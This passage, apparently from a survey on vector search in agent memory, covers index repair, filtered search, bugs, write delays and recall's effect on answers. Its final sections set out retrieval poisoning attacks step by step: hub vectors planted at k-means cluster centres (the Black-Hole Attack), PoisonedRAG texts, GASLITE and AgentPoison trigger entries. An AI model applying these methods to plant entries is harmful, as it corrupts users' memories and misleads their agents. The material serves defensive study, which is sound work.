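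Their remedies are a changed replacement rule, which slows the loss, and a small second index. To build the second index, the system searches the main index for every point it holds and separately indexes those that never turn up in the results. It then runs each query on both indexes.

#### What databases do about it

Some systems now repair the graph at each deletion. Microsoft's *Azure Cosmos DB with DiskANN Part 4* (2025), a blog post about the company's cloud database, gives agent memories as one reason. It reports tests of streams of insertions and deletions on one to ten million text embeddings. In the hardest test, the vectors fall into 64 clusters, and each of five rounds inserts and then deletes a random share of every cluster, so the number of vectors on each topic rises and falls. Recall held up with the repairs. According to the post, many databases just drop the vector without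 repairing the graph, which can significantly degrade recall. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but the independent comparison above also found that deletion without repair lost recall fastest.

Some systems let damage to the index build up and repair it in batches, or rebuild the index after a fixed share of changes. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) tested repairing when recall on a small set of test queries started to drop, and found no advantage over a fixed schedule with the same repair budget. The paper's first version had reported a gain, but it came from a mistake in computing the baseline. For most agents, then, a nightly or weekly rebuild is a reasonable choice, and for a small store it takes little time.

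### Filters

Suppose an agent's database holds many users' memories, and one user owns 1% of the rows. When she asks a question, the agent searches for the ten of her entries nearest to it. The database can filter by user after, during or before the search.

When the filter runs after the search, the index searches everyone's memories with ef_search at 100, then discards the entries that belong to other people. If 1% of the entries belong to the user and they are spread evenly, about one of the 100 candidates is hers. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none is, and almost no chance of getting ten. To expect k = 10 of her entries, the search has to fetch k divided by the share that passes the filter, here 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 candidates, and search again if that yields too few, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIEVE*.

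Similar entries can lower recall more than evenly spread ones. In a store where 100,000 users each have an allergy entry, the question "what am I allergic to?" is about equally close to all of those entries, so the user's own could rank anywhere among them.

*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on up to 2.6 million embeddings of film synopses and reviews, with filters such as a minimum rating. PostgreSQL's pgvector extension often applied the filter after the search, which could leave too few results. PostgreSQL's query planner frequently chose this method even when an exact search of the rows that passed the filter would have had perfect recall in about the same time.

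A search can apply the filter while it walks the graph, in one of two ways. The first visits nodes whether or not they match the filter but keeps only matching entries as results, and it doesn't stop until it has ef_search of them. If a share s of the entries match, it explores about ef_search / s nodes. The second, called ACORN-1, moves only through matching nodes, looking up to two links ahead. This is much faster, but when few nodes match, the search runs out of nodes to visit.

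*RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) compared the two on the same graphs. The table shows the results for 25 million image embeddings, with a random filter and both k and ef_search set to 100.

| Share of entries that pass | Recall, all nodes | Time, all nodes | Recall, passing nodes only | Time, passing nodes only | Queries with under 100 results, passing nodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.955 | 30 ms | 0.729 | 3.6 ms | 0.9% |
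| 1% | 0.960 | 77 ms | 0.409 | 3.7 ms | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.963 | 146 ms | 0.120 | 3.2 ms | 43.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.969 | 617 ms | 0.003 | 0.1 ms | 100% |

A short list of results hints to the agent that something went wrong, but a full list can also have low recall. When 1% of entries passed the filter, nine in ten queries returned a full list of 100, yet average recall was 0.41. When 0.5% passed, ACORN-1's recall was at most 0.53 on the three datasets in this comparison, even with ef_search at 1,600.

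Lucene (the library inside Elasticsearch), Weaviate, Qdrant and Vespa all use versions of ACORN-1. Their users won't necessarily see these collapses, because each system implements the method differently and some, such as Elasticsearch and Vespa, can switch to exact search when few rows pass the filter. Kim and Choe's own method lets the walk cross a limited number of non-passing nodes to reach ones that pass. It reached a recall of 0.95 on every dataset in their main comparison. When 1% of rows passed, it reached 0.9 between 1.3 and 8.4 times as fast as the search through all nodes.

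Filtered search is harder still when the entries that pass the filter lie far from the query. When Kim and Choe chose four fifths of the passing entries from those farthest from the query, the search through all nodes took about five times as many steps, and ACORN-1's recall fell below 0.05 when 1% of entries passed the filter.

When the database filters before searching, it looks up which rows belong to the user and then compares the query with each of them exactly. If the filter passes 0.1% of 25 million entries, that takes 25,000 comparisons, whereas a graph search that also walks through non-matching nodes would have to explore about 100,000 nodes. Kim and Choe found exact search of the passing rows fastest when the filter passes less than about 0.5% of entries, provided that the database already has a list of those rows. An ordinary index on the user label supplies the list.

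One person's memories are usually far below 0.5% of a large shared store. At Malkov and Yashunin's old timing, exact search through 2,000 entries would take under a millisecond. Milvus, an open-source vector database, switches to exact search automatically. The version that Amanbayev and colleagues tested does so whenever the filter excludes more than 93% of the entries. For milder filters, it keeps nodes that fail the filter on a separate list so they don't crowd out results. With pgvector, the developer should put an index on the user column and check which plan the database chooses.

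Search is difficult when a filter is neither very narrow nor very broad, such as when a company-wide agent searches one department's five million records out of a hundred million. Exact search is slow in these cases, and graph search is unreliable or slow. *SIEVE* builds extra, smaller indexes for the most common filters. This made searches up to eight times faster than existing methods, with at most 2.15 times the memory of a single HNSW index.

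### Bugs and late writes

The problems above occur in software that works as designed, but bugs can also cause missed matches. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, read 1,671 merged bug fixes from 15 open-source vector databases and libraries and confirmed 1,463 bugs. The largest group, 57.3%, was functional failures such as missing matches, inaccurate results and inconsistent indexes, while crashes made up 15.1%.

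Some of the causes directly affect agent memory. The index may not pick up a change to the underlying data, so searches return outdated entries or miss new ones. A filter may also wrongly include or exclude rows, which in a per-user filter can show a user's memories to someone else or hide them from that user. In the search library Faiss, an IVF search with badly set parameters could return the placeholder ID −1 in place of some results.

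Only 4% of the bugs were in the index itself, while 48.6% were in the code that handles queries. These figures count bugs that developers found and fixed, so they don't show how often lookups go wrong in practice. They are still a reason to test the whole path, including filters and updates, as well as the index's recall.

An entry can also be missing because the system hasn't finished writing it. Omri and colleagues tested this with 20 tasks, each split into several sessions that depended on earlier ones, with a new session arriving every five seconds. When writes ran in the background, Mem0, A-Mem, Letta, MIRIX and SimpleMem answered from stores that were one or more sessions behind. Keyword search and plain embedding search over raw text stayed up to date. Writing one session took from about a millisecond for keyword search to around ten seconds for Mem0 and MIRIX, and some writes took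 more than 100 seconds. Mem0 and MIRIX are slower because they call a language model to extract and merge facts.

If each write takes ten seconds, a new session arrives every five seconds, and the system handles one write at a time, then after 20 sessions it has saved only about ten of them. Making each session wait for the previous write keeps the memory current but delays the user.

People rarely start a new session within five seconds of the last, and someone who mentions an allergy in March and asks for a dessert in June won't notice a delay in storing that fact. The delay matters when a user opens a new chat right after correcting the agent, or when several agents work in parallel and read each other's notes. Exact search doesn't help in these cases because the entry isn't in the store yet. A simple safeguard is to save the raw text immediately and search it along with the extracted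 facts while the slower extraction finishes.

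## Whether missed memories change what an agent answers

A missed entry does harm only if the model would have answered differently with it in the prompt. Often the answer would have been the same, since the other results may carry the same information, the model may know the answer from training, or the request may have nothing to do with the user's past.

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 users, each of whom asked an agent for help with 31 everyday tasks, such as deciding whether to pay off a loan early. An agent with no memory completed 99.9% of the tasks, and so did agents with four different memory systems. The tasks were meant to draw out facts about the user, so an agent could do them without information from earlier sessions.

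### Replacing true neighbours with near misses

The most direct evidence on recall comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up passages in a document collection and pastes them into the prompt. Memory lookup works the same way. *LEANN* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a compact index for laptops and phones, gives the usual rule of thumb that RAG typically needs a recall of at least 0.9 to keep its answers good. But Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, lowered recall to 0.4 and found that answers hardly changed.

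The experiment used five question sets. For each question, it found the ten nearest passages by MiniLM embedding. To simulate a recall of 0.4, it replaced six of them with the passages ranked 11th to 16th. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then answered the question from the altered list. The paper simulated the misses because a real HNSW index usually has a recall close to 1 on collections this small.

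Three measures compared each answer with a reference answer: the cosine similarity of their embeddings, BERTScore (which uses embeddings to match the two texts word by word), and a grade out of 10 from a language model. People wrote the reference answers for the first three datasets in the table, and Llama itself wrote those for the last two from the true ten passages. The ranges cover all recall levels from 0.4 to 1.0.

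| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Similarity | BERTScore | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 200 | 66,581 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.75–0.76 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 200 | 78,675 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.76 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 200 | 3,358 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.80 | 8.66–8.73 |
| SciFact | 292 | 5,183 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.86–0.87 | 8.80–8.92 |
| NFCorpus | 117 | 3,633 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.81–0.84 | 8.71–8.83 |

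The largest drop from the score at full recall was 5.7%, for similarity on NFCorpus. On HotpotQA, similarity was highest at a recall of 0.6, which the paper attributes to chance differences in wording.

Dimitropoulos explains the flat scores by distance. Many passages lie almost equally far from a question, so the 11th nearest is nearly as close as the 10th. The paper proposes a measure that captures this:

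1/Ratio@k = k / Σ (d̃ᵢ / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the query to its i-th true neighbour, d̃ᵢ is the distance to the i-th result, and the sum runs over all k positions. The value is 1 if the results are as close as the true neighbours. At a recall of 0.4 it was still 0.93 on MS MARCO and about 0.98 on the other four datasets. If close results are good enough, aiming for high recall wastes a lot of computation. In a separate speed test at k = 100, HNSW computed on average 9.4 times as many distances to reach a recall of 0.95 as to reach a 1/Ratio of 0.95.

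Real index misses may do more harm than this experiment suggests, for several reasons. The experiment's replacements were the closest ones possible, whereas the worst HNSW searches in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' image test returned many vectors from outside the true top 100. The experiment also lowered recall equally on every question, while real misses concentrate on some queries. Dimitropoulos mentions a RAG test by the same group in which systems with similar average recall gave noticeably different answers.

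It's also unclear how much Llama needed the passages. The experiment had no run without passages and none with a recall below 0.4, and the grades were close to 9 at every recall level. The method description also doesn't specify which six true neighbours the experiment removed. If they were the six lowest-ranked, the prompt always included the four best passages.

### Counting only the relevant misses

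Recall@k penalises every missed neighbour equally, whether or not it would have helped. Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, count only the ones that would. They find the true top k with exact search and ask a judge, either a person or a language model, which of these are relevant to the query. Then they compute

semantic recall = |R ∩ SN| / |SN|

where R is the set of results and SN is the set of relevant items among the true top k. Suppose exact search returns ten entries, two of them relevant, and the index returns nine of the ten. Ordinary recall is 0.9 either way. Semantic recall is 1 if the missing entry is irrelevant and 0.5 if it is one of the relevant two. Embedding misses don't count, because SN contains only items that exact search finds. The measure therefore covers exactly the index misses that could affect an answer.

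Kuffo and colleagues ran 250 general-knowledge questions against the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, using a ScaNN index with compressed vectors and k = 100. Average recall was 0.863. Semantic recall, which counts only the passages that Gemini 2.5 judged relevant, was 0.932, so about half of the apparent loss was harmless. Around 40% of the questions had at most 15 relevant passages in the true top 100. The irrelevant ones were almost equally distant from the question, so a tiny error could swap one for another. When the team tuned the index for semantic recall instead of ordinary recall, searches used 14% fewer computing resources and semantic recall stayed the same.

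The other half of the loss was real, and it fell mostly on questions with few relevant passages:

| Relevant passages in the true top 100 | Recall | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.762 | 0.903 |
| 20 to 79 | 0.903 | 0.937 |
| 80 or more | 0.976 | 0.978 |

In a test on 542,166 Thai documents with an IVF index and k = 20, recall was 0.75 and semantic recall was 0.85. Of the questions, 60% had at most four relevant neighbours. Questions to an agent's memory may also have few relevant entries. "What am I allergic to?" might have only one, and then its semantic recall is either 0 or 1.

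### Facts with no substitute

Dimitropoulos also tested image classification, where a near miss is often as good as a true neighbour because one handwritten 7 can stand in for another. With recall at 0.4, the share of results from the right class was still at least 94% of its value under exact search. In an agent's memory, a fact may appear in only one entry, such as an allergy the user mentioned once, and no other entry can replace it if the search misses it.

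Distance measures can't detect this difference. In an invented example, the five entries nearest to a question are at distances 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55, and a sixth is at 0.56. The nearest is the allergy entry. An index that misses it returns the other five, which gives a recall@5 of 0.8 and a 1/Ratio@5 of 0.98, but the agent doesn't get the only entry it needed.

None of these studies varied how many copies of a fact the store holds, which would be an easy way to test this, so the evidence is indirect. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicate evidence as a separate variable but keeps it fixed in its experiments.

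Ma and colleagues simulated users who each had 31 hidden facts, which came out gradually in conversation. A model then tried to reconstruct every fact from the agent's memory, once using the whole store and once using only the top five search results, and a judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Scores for the user's preferences about how to be helped, such as tone and format, were 0.02 to 0.05 lower with search than with the whole store. Scores for the other four categories, which included skills, knowledge and past events, were 0.06 to 0.20 lower. A user is likely to show a preference for short answers in many conversations, which gives a search many chances to find it, while past events often came up only once. This fits the idea that searches are less likely to miss repeated facts, although the categories differ in other ways too.

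The HotpotQA results suggest otherwise. HotpotQA questions are written to need two particular Wikipedia passages, yet answer quality in Dimitropoulos's experiment changed as little on them as on the other datasets. But a language model may have learned the facts in those passages during training, and it can't have learned a private user's allergy that way.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much a missing personal fact worsens an agent's answers. Their indirect requests, such as the one for a macaron recipe, depend on a stored fact about the user. They scored the answers a second time without looking at what was in the prompt. With the fact in the prompt, 86% of answers gave the right warning or advice. With six memory systems, which rarely retrieved the fact, 18% to 30% did, a drop of 56 to 67 percentage points. Some of the memory systems' correct answers came from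 luck or general caution. One system gave a macaron recipe without having found the allergy, but added that macarons contain almonds and that people with allergies should be careful. The tasks were selected so that the fact matters, so the average drop over everyday requests must be far smaller.

### Where memory failures arise

Several benchmarks are meant to show whether an agent failed to store a fact, find it or use it. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records every operation of a memory system, from the first message to the final answer, as a graph showing which outputs fed into which later steps. Annotators then look for the earliest faulty operation that, if fixed, would have made the answer correct. The table compares this approach with the others.

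| Study | Was the fact stored? | Did the search return it? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ask for the fact directly | Look for it in the prompt | Put it in the prompt and make the request |
| Ma and colleagues | Reconstruct it from the whole store | Reconstruct it from the top five results | No separate test |
| Garg and colleagues | Look for it, and its details, in the whole store | Look for it in the top k | Check the answer when the search returned it |
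| Deng and colleagues | Trace the operations that wrote it | Trace the search and any filtering | Trace the final answer |
| Yuan and colleagues | No separate test | Judge whether each result is relevant | Compare answers with and without memory |
| Shao and colleagues | Keep the sessions that contain it fixed | No separate test | No separate test |

None of the six has a separate category for index misses. In most of them, though, index misses are probably rare, because the store is so small that an HNSW search with ef_search at 100 would examine a large part of it. Li and colleagues used about 490 chunks of conversation, and Yuan and colleagues had about 200 three-turn chunks per conversation. The main stores in Ma and colleagues' test held 109 to 204 entries on average, and Garg and colleagues' test of related preferences has 340 facts in total.

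#### Embedding misses

The misses Li and colleagues report seem to come from the embeddings rather than the index. Their simplest system retrieved five of 487 chunks, so a random choice would have included the needed one 1.0% of the time. With MiniLM embeddings, it retrieved that chunk for 0.8% of indirect requests (one of 125). Another system, A-Mem, returned ten notes from a store of the same size, where chance would give 2.1%. It found the needed note 2.4% of the time with MiniLM and 12% with the larger embedding model. Li and colleagues mostly don't say what index the systems used. But they measured the similarities with an embedding model that had played no part in choosing the tasks, and the needed facts were no closer to the requests than unrelated entries were, so exact search would also have ranked them too low.

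Searching more didn't solve the problem. A-RAG, a system that could search and read for up to fifteen rounds, found the fact in 5.6% of cases with MiniLM and 11.2% with the larger embedding. To find a cat owner's entry from a question about lilies, an agent would have to remember that lilies are poisonous to cats and then search for cats. Li and colleagues got much better results by skipping the search. After every session, a model rewrote a single file about the user, at most 200 lines long, and the whole file went into every prompt. This method handled 69% of the indirect requests. A file that short can't hold everything, so the method works only if the facts that will matter later survive each rewrite.

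Yuan and colleagues describe their embedding search as comparing the query with every stored entry, which makes it exact. One of their set-ups stored the raw conversation, so nothing was lost in writing. With embedding search on that store, 15.8% of the questions failed because the prompt lacked the needed information. Almost all of these failures should therefore be embedding misses. The figure fell to 11.4% when the system pooled candidates from embedding and keyword search and had a language model choose the best five.

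#### Entries that are stored but out of reach

In Ma and colleagues' test, three systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and a store of raw conversation turns) scored 0.61 to 0.62 when the model could read the whole store, and 0.47 to 0.54 when it saw only the top five search results. Ma and colleagues also checked the transcripts to see which facts had come up in conversation. The model recovered 66% to 67% of those facts from the whole store and 48% to 57% through search. The store of raw turns had dropped nothing but still scored only 0.62, so the model must also have missed some of what the stores contained.

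Searching sometimes works better than reading everything. A fourth system, Mem-T, scored 0.47 from the top five results and 0.13 from the full store. It had written 471 entries of about 1,000 characters each, too many to fit in the reading model's prompt.

The five-result limit might explain part of the loss for the other three, since entries ranked sixth or lower are not returned even with a perfect index. It is less clear whether this loss affects later conversations. Ma and colleagues gave the retrieved memories to a model asked to answer in keeping with the user's personality. Its average score, out of 5, was 3.88 with no memory and between 4.10 and 4.13 with the three systems. The system with the highest recovery score also did best here, but the three were nearly tied.

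Garg and colleagues found retrieval failures mostly on questions that need several entries together. In one test, the entries form a chain in which sipping espresso leads to calling one's mother, then planning a day trip, then packing snacks, then taking photos. The agent must say what the espresso finally leads to. The last entry has nothing in common with the question, so a similarity search is unlikely to return it. Returning more entries helped with another kind of question, such as which hats to pack for a trip, where each of the user's favourite hats has its own entry. It helped little when the stored entries had already lost important details. A plain store of unedited conversations avoided that loss but had more retrieval failures, because nothing linked the scattered facts.

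Deng and colleagues annotated 160 failures from four systems and found that retrieval errors were frequent in all three that used search. They attribute this partly to a limit of ten results. In EverMemOS, one of the systems, some errors occurred because the search found the right memory but a final re-ranking step pushed it out of the top ten. Replacing the index wouldn't fix these errors, because neither the index nor the embedding caused them.

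Tracing by hand is slow, so Deng and colleagues also had a model do it. GPT-5.4 named the right type of error in 54% of cases and the right operation in 38%. A second version that searched the log by keyword found the right operation in 46%. The diagnoses were still accurate enough to be useful. After Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite Mem0's prompts over three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, rose from 59% to 67%.

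### Adding only irrelevant history

Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent can still use a fact after its history has grown. For each question, they kept the sessions that contain the answer and added 100, 200, 300 or 400 unrelated ones. The largest histories were about a million tokens long. Each question relied on an average of 1.2 sessions, so the answer was usually in one place. An agent passed if it answered correctly with at most two calls to its memory.

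With a memory system called HippoRAG, the pass rate on LongMemEval fell substantially for all three sizes of the Qwen3 model that they tested.

| Model and memory system | No added sessions | 400 added sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HippoRAG | 78.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiCoMemory | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% |
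| Qwen3-235B, LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG's agents never exceeded the two-call limit, so the additional failures were all wrong answers. Performance held steady with LiCoMemory, which lets the agent look things up in several steps. The smallest model had trouble with LiCoMemory from the start, mainly because the model often made too many calls. The declines on LoCoMo were smaller.

A drop like HippoRAG's could have three causes. More unrelated sessions add entries that may rank above the needed one, which is an embedding miss. An approximate index also misses more as the store grows if its settings stay the same. The right entry may also be among the results, but the others may mislead the model. Shao and colleagues didn't check whether the needed evidence was among the results, so we can't distinguish these causes from their data.

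### Comparing exact and approximate search

One experiment would isolate the index: answering the same questions from the same store, once with exact search and once with the approximate index. It would go like this:

1. Build a store, then freeze it.
2. Embed each question once, and run both searches with the same k and the same filters.
3. Where the two lists are identical, stop. The index made no difference to that question.
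4. Where they differ, have the same model answer from each list, and have a judge who doesn't know which is which score both answers.
5. Repeat step 4 with the exact list twice, because a model can answer differently even when the prompt is the same. The index's effect is whatever goes beyond this background variation.

None of the six memory benchmarks above includes this comparison. Ma and colleagues come closest by comparing reading the memories in full with searching them, but that measures the effect of the whole search step, including the limit of five results. Dimitropoulos isolated the effect of recall, but used document collections and simulated misses.

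The effect of missed memories on accuracy could be too small to detect on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose exact search returns the needed entry for 80% of questions, the index misses 5% of those entries, and each such miss turns a right answer into a wrong one 60% of the time. The index then lowers accuracy by 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 2.4 percentage points. That is three answers on a benchmark of 125 tasks, which is hard to distinguish from noise, and about 37 answers on a benchmark of 1,540 questions.

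The choice of store matters even more. With a few hundred entries, the two searches would return nearly the same lists, and the experiment would correctly find that the index doesn't matter for a single user with a small store. To find out whether it matters elsewhere, the test would need the conditions in which indexes do badly: a store shared by many users, narrow filters, months of deletions and several languages. It should also report results by user group, since an average loss of 2.4 points could mean about 20 points for an eighth of the users and almost none for the rest.

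When systems such as Mem0 search the store before a write and miss an outdated entry, they keep it. Experiments that freeze the store don't capture this effect. To measure it, experimenters would have to let each version of the system build its own store from the same conversations, then compare the stores' contents as well as the answers.

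## How crafted entries can win many searches

A lookup can also go wrong when an entry that shouldn't be there takes one of the k places in the results. It only has to be closer to the query than the entries it displaces. An attacker who knows the question in advance can write a text that resembles it. Otherwise, the attacker can try to create a hub, a stored vector that appears among the nearest results of unusually many queries.

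Hubs exist even without an attacker. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) reports that a small share of the points in a high-dimensional space, the hubs, appears in a disproportionate number of the other points' nearest-neighbour lists. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that this imbalance grows with the number of dimensions.

A crafted hub can be the top result for far more searches than a natural one. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched for images by caption. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 captions, while one image they altered using 100 random queries was the top result for more than 21,000.

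### Why a vector in the middle is close to everything

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) found that randomly paired texts have clearly positive cosine similarity in several popular embedding models, whereas pairs of random vectors would have a similarity near 0.

Suppose that each embedding has length one and consists of a part along a common direction m and a part of its own at right angles to m:

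x = a m + √(1 − a²) u

Here m and u also have length one, and a is the same for every text. With hundreds of dimensions, the individual parts of two unrelated texts are nearly at right angles to each other, so u₁ · u₂ ≈ 0. Then

cos(x₁, x₂) = a² + (1 − a²)(u₁ · u₂) ≈ a²

cos(x, m) = a

With a = 0.5, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.5 with m. An attacker who stores a vector at m therefore has an entry closer to any query than unrelated entries are.

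A true match with a cosine above 0.5 still ranks above a vector planted at m. Suppose a user asks what she is allergic to, k is 5, and the five best entries have cosines of 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.33 with her question. One planted vector comes third and pushes out the entry at 0.33. Five copies push out three entries and leave the best two, so the prompt contains her allergy and three texts from the attacker. When she later asks for a dessert, the allergy entry might have a cosine of only 0.4 with the request. The five copies would then keep it out of the prompt even if it was the best real entry.

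The calculation assumes a large number of dimensions, d. An unrelated entry beats the planted vector if u₁ · u₂ is above 1/3. This product typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. If the individual parts point in random directions, about one unrelated entry in six beats the planted vector when d is 10. When d is 100, three or four in 10,000 do, and when d is 768, practically none do.

In the formula, the gap between the two cosines is a − a², which peaks at 0.25 when a = 0.5. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured gaps of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.24 for three embedding models on the HotpotQA passages.

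With straight-line distance, the reason is Pythagoras' theorem. *GICDM* (2026) explains that random vectors in many dimensions satisfy ‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖², with lengths measured from the centre of the data. A shorter y is therefore nearer to every x, as in Daliri and colleagues' proof, where the shortest vector was nearest to all the others. A vector at the centre has length zero, so its squared distance to a typical entry is about half that between two typical entries. Deleting the natural hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs.

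Real embeddings also group by topic, which the formula ignores. In a large store, a query often has several entries on its own topic that are closer to it than the centre is. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this on stores of 100 to 100,000 entries. In small stores, the centre of the whole store was often nearer than any real entry, but this became rarer as the store grew. They then split each store into clusters of about 100 entries and tested the centre of each cluster. At every store size, a cluster centre was nearer by cosine than any real entry for at least 74% of vectors. By this measure, a single central vector would win the largest share of searches in a small store, such as a personal one with a few hundred entries.

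### The Black-Hole Attack

The same team built the Black-Hole Attack on this result. It works as follows:

1. Obtain embeddings that resemble those in the store, or those of the queries people will send to it.
2. Group them into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
3. Insert several vectors very close to each centre, and attach any text to them.

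A crafted entry near the centre has few real entries to compete with. Li, Zhou and colleagues plotted the distances from stored vectors to the centre, both for the whole store and for individual clusters, and found almost none nearby.

They inserted vectors equal to 1% of the store. When placed around a single centre, these vectors took about 30% of the places in the top ten results. With centres for more than 3,000 clusters, the authors report a share of roughly 80%, but only some of their detailed results come close to that. The table shows results for the embedding model BGE, with 3,000 test queries per dataset. NQ (Natural Questions) is a set of questions with passages from Wikipedia.

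| Dataset | Top-ten places taken: exact | HNSW | IVF | Queries affected: exact | HNSW | IVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73% | 78% | 74% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| NQ | 58% | 59% | 59% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 30% | 31% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 48% |

The last three columns show the retrieval success rate, which is the share of queries that return at least one planted entry. The highest rate under exact search was 94.4%. Li, Zhou and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but other studies usually use that term for the share of queries on which the planted entry changes the answer or action as the attacker intended.

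The choice of index made little difference because this attack depends on where the vectors lie, not on how an index links them. Other attacks are tailored to the HNSW graph. Here, HNSW returned slightly more planted vectors than exact search for every model and dataset, so approximate search gave no protection.

Planting vectors at a rate of 1% means adding 88,000 to the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, but only ten to a single user's store of 1,000 entries. Most clusters had 500 to 1,000 entries, so 1% comes to about five to ten planted vectors per cluster, roughly enough to fill a top-ten list. That would explain why raising the rate to 1.5% added less than half a percentage point on each dataset. At 0.1%, with embeddings from the model Contriever, the planted vectors took 41% of the places on HotpotQA and 15% on MS MARCO, compared with 77% and 55% at 1%.

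The attack was weaker when a query had close matches in the store, as the calculation predicts, but it still clearly affected the best-matched queries. It was much weaker on older kinds of vectors with 96 to 128 dimensions, where planted vectors took 11% to 26% of the places.

Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on answers by attacking the store behind LongRAG, a question-answering system. Its F1 score, which measures how well answers match the reference answers, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that need several facts. So the planted entries crowded out useful passages, but F1 doesn't measure how often the system said what the attacker wanted.

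#### What the attacker needs to access

The strongest version of the attacker can export every vector in the store, but a random-looking tenth may be enough, depending on the dataset. With 10% of the vectors, the planted entries took 62% of top-ten places on HotpotQA, most of the effect of a full export. They took 26% on NQ and 19% on MS MARCO, compared with 52% and 55% after a full export.

An attacker who can't read the store but knows its embedding model can use public questions instead. He embeds the questions, clusters them and places vectors at the cluster centres. In tests on 14 datasets, these vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten search results on ten of the datasets. They took 93% on HotpotQA, compared with 77% for the attacker with a full export, and 82% on a collection of 138 million documents, compared with 64%.

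Questions from different sources resemble one another in form, so their embeddings gather in similar regions, away from the documents. A crafted entry placed at the centre of a group of questions is therefore likely to be retrieved for other questions too. On the four datasets where the method did badly, queries and documents had nearly the same distribution. An agent's queries also tend to differ in form from its entries, so agent memory may be closer to the ten datasets where the method worked.

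The attacker can also publish a dataset that contains the planted vectors and wait for a developer to load it. On three public collections of precomputed embeddings, planted vectors reached the top ten for at least 93% of queries and took 71% to 76% of the places.

Every version of this attack requires the attacker to insert vectors directly. Someone with stolen write access or the publisher of a dataset with precomputed embeddings can do this. But most people who can influence an agent's memory, such as a colleague in a shared chat or the author of a web page that the agent reads, supply only text, and the system computes the embedding. They would have to find a text whose embedding lies near the chosen centre, and the emptiness of that region suggests that the embeddings of ordinary texts rarely fall there.

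Per-user filters are another obstacle. If a database returns only entries with a user's label, planted vectors need that label too. Filtering after the search would help the attacker, because planted vectors with other people's labels could push the user's own entries out of the candidate list. Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't test filtered searches.

### Attacks that supply only text

Text-based attacks are older, and each relies on some knowledge of the queries. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) targets individual questions that the attacker knows in advance. GASLITE (Ben-Tov and Sharif) mainly targets all questions on a topic. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants entries that come up only when a query contains a particular trigger phrase.

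| Method | Knowledge of the queries | Knowledge of the embedding model | What the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | The exact question | None needed | Five texts per question |
| GASLITE | Sample questions on the topic | The model's weights | About ten texts per topic |
| AgentPoison | The query must contain the trigger | The weights of the model or a similar one | 2 to 20 entries, written into the store |
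| Black-Hole Attack | None, or public questions | Which model it is, or a copy of some stored vectors | Vectors equal to about 1% of the store |

#### One known question

A PoisonedRAG text contains the target question itself, which places the text's embedding close to the question's, and a passage written by a language model to support the attacker's false answer. Zou and colleagues added five such texts for each of 100 target questions to the 2.7 million passages of NQ. The system, which used Google's PaLM 2 model, then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

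Both the question and the false passage contribute to the attack. A text that only repeated the question reached the results as reliably as the full text but changed just 3% of the answers. The false passage alone changed 69%.

Unlike a hub, a text aimed at one question can outrank the true match, because its cosine similarity with the question can be almost 1. Copying the question doesn't always work. When Ben-Tov and Sharif filled texts with copies of the question, the texts reached the top ten for about a third of questions with the MiniLM embedding model and 90% with Arctic. When they used GASLITE to choose the words instead, their texts ranked first for all 50 test questions on all nine models.

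An attacker may need only a few words of a question to get a planted text retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five texts for each of 162 long SciFact queries, with each text containing only a few of the query's words. Two random content words put a planted text in the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and four words did so for 89.5%. However, the store had only 5,183 documents, and the search combined keyword matching with an older way of comparing texts. When the team tested full questions with a modern embedding model, planted texts reached the top ten every time.

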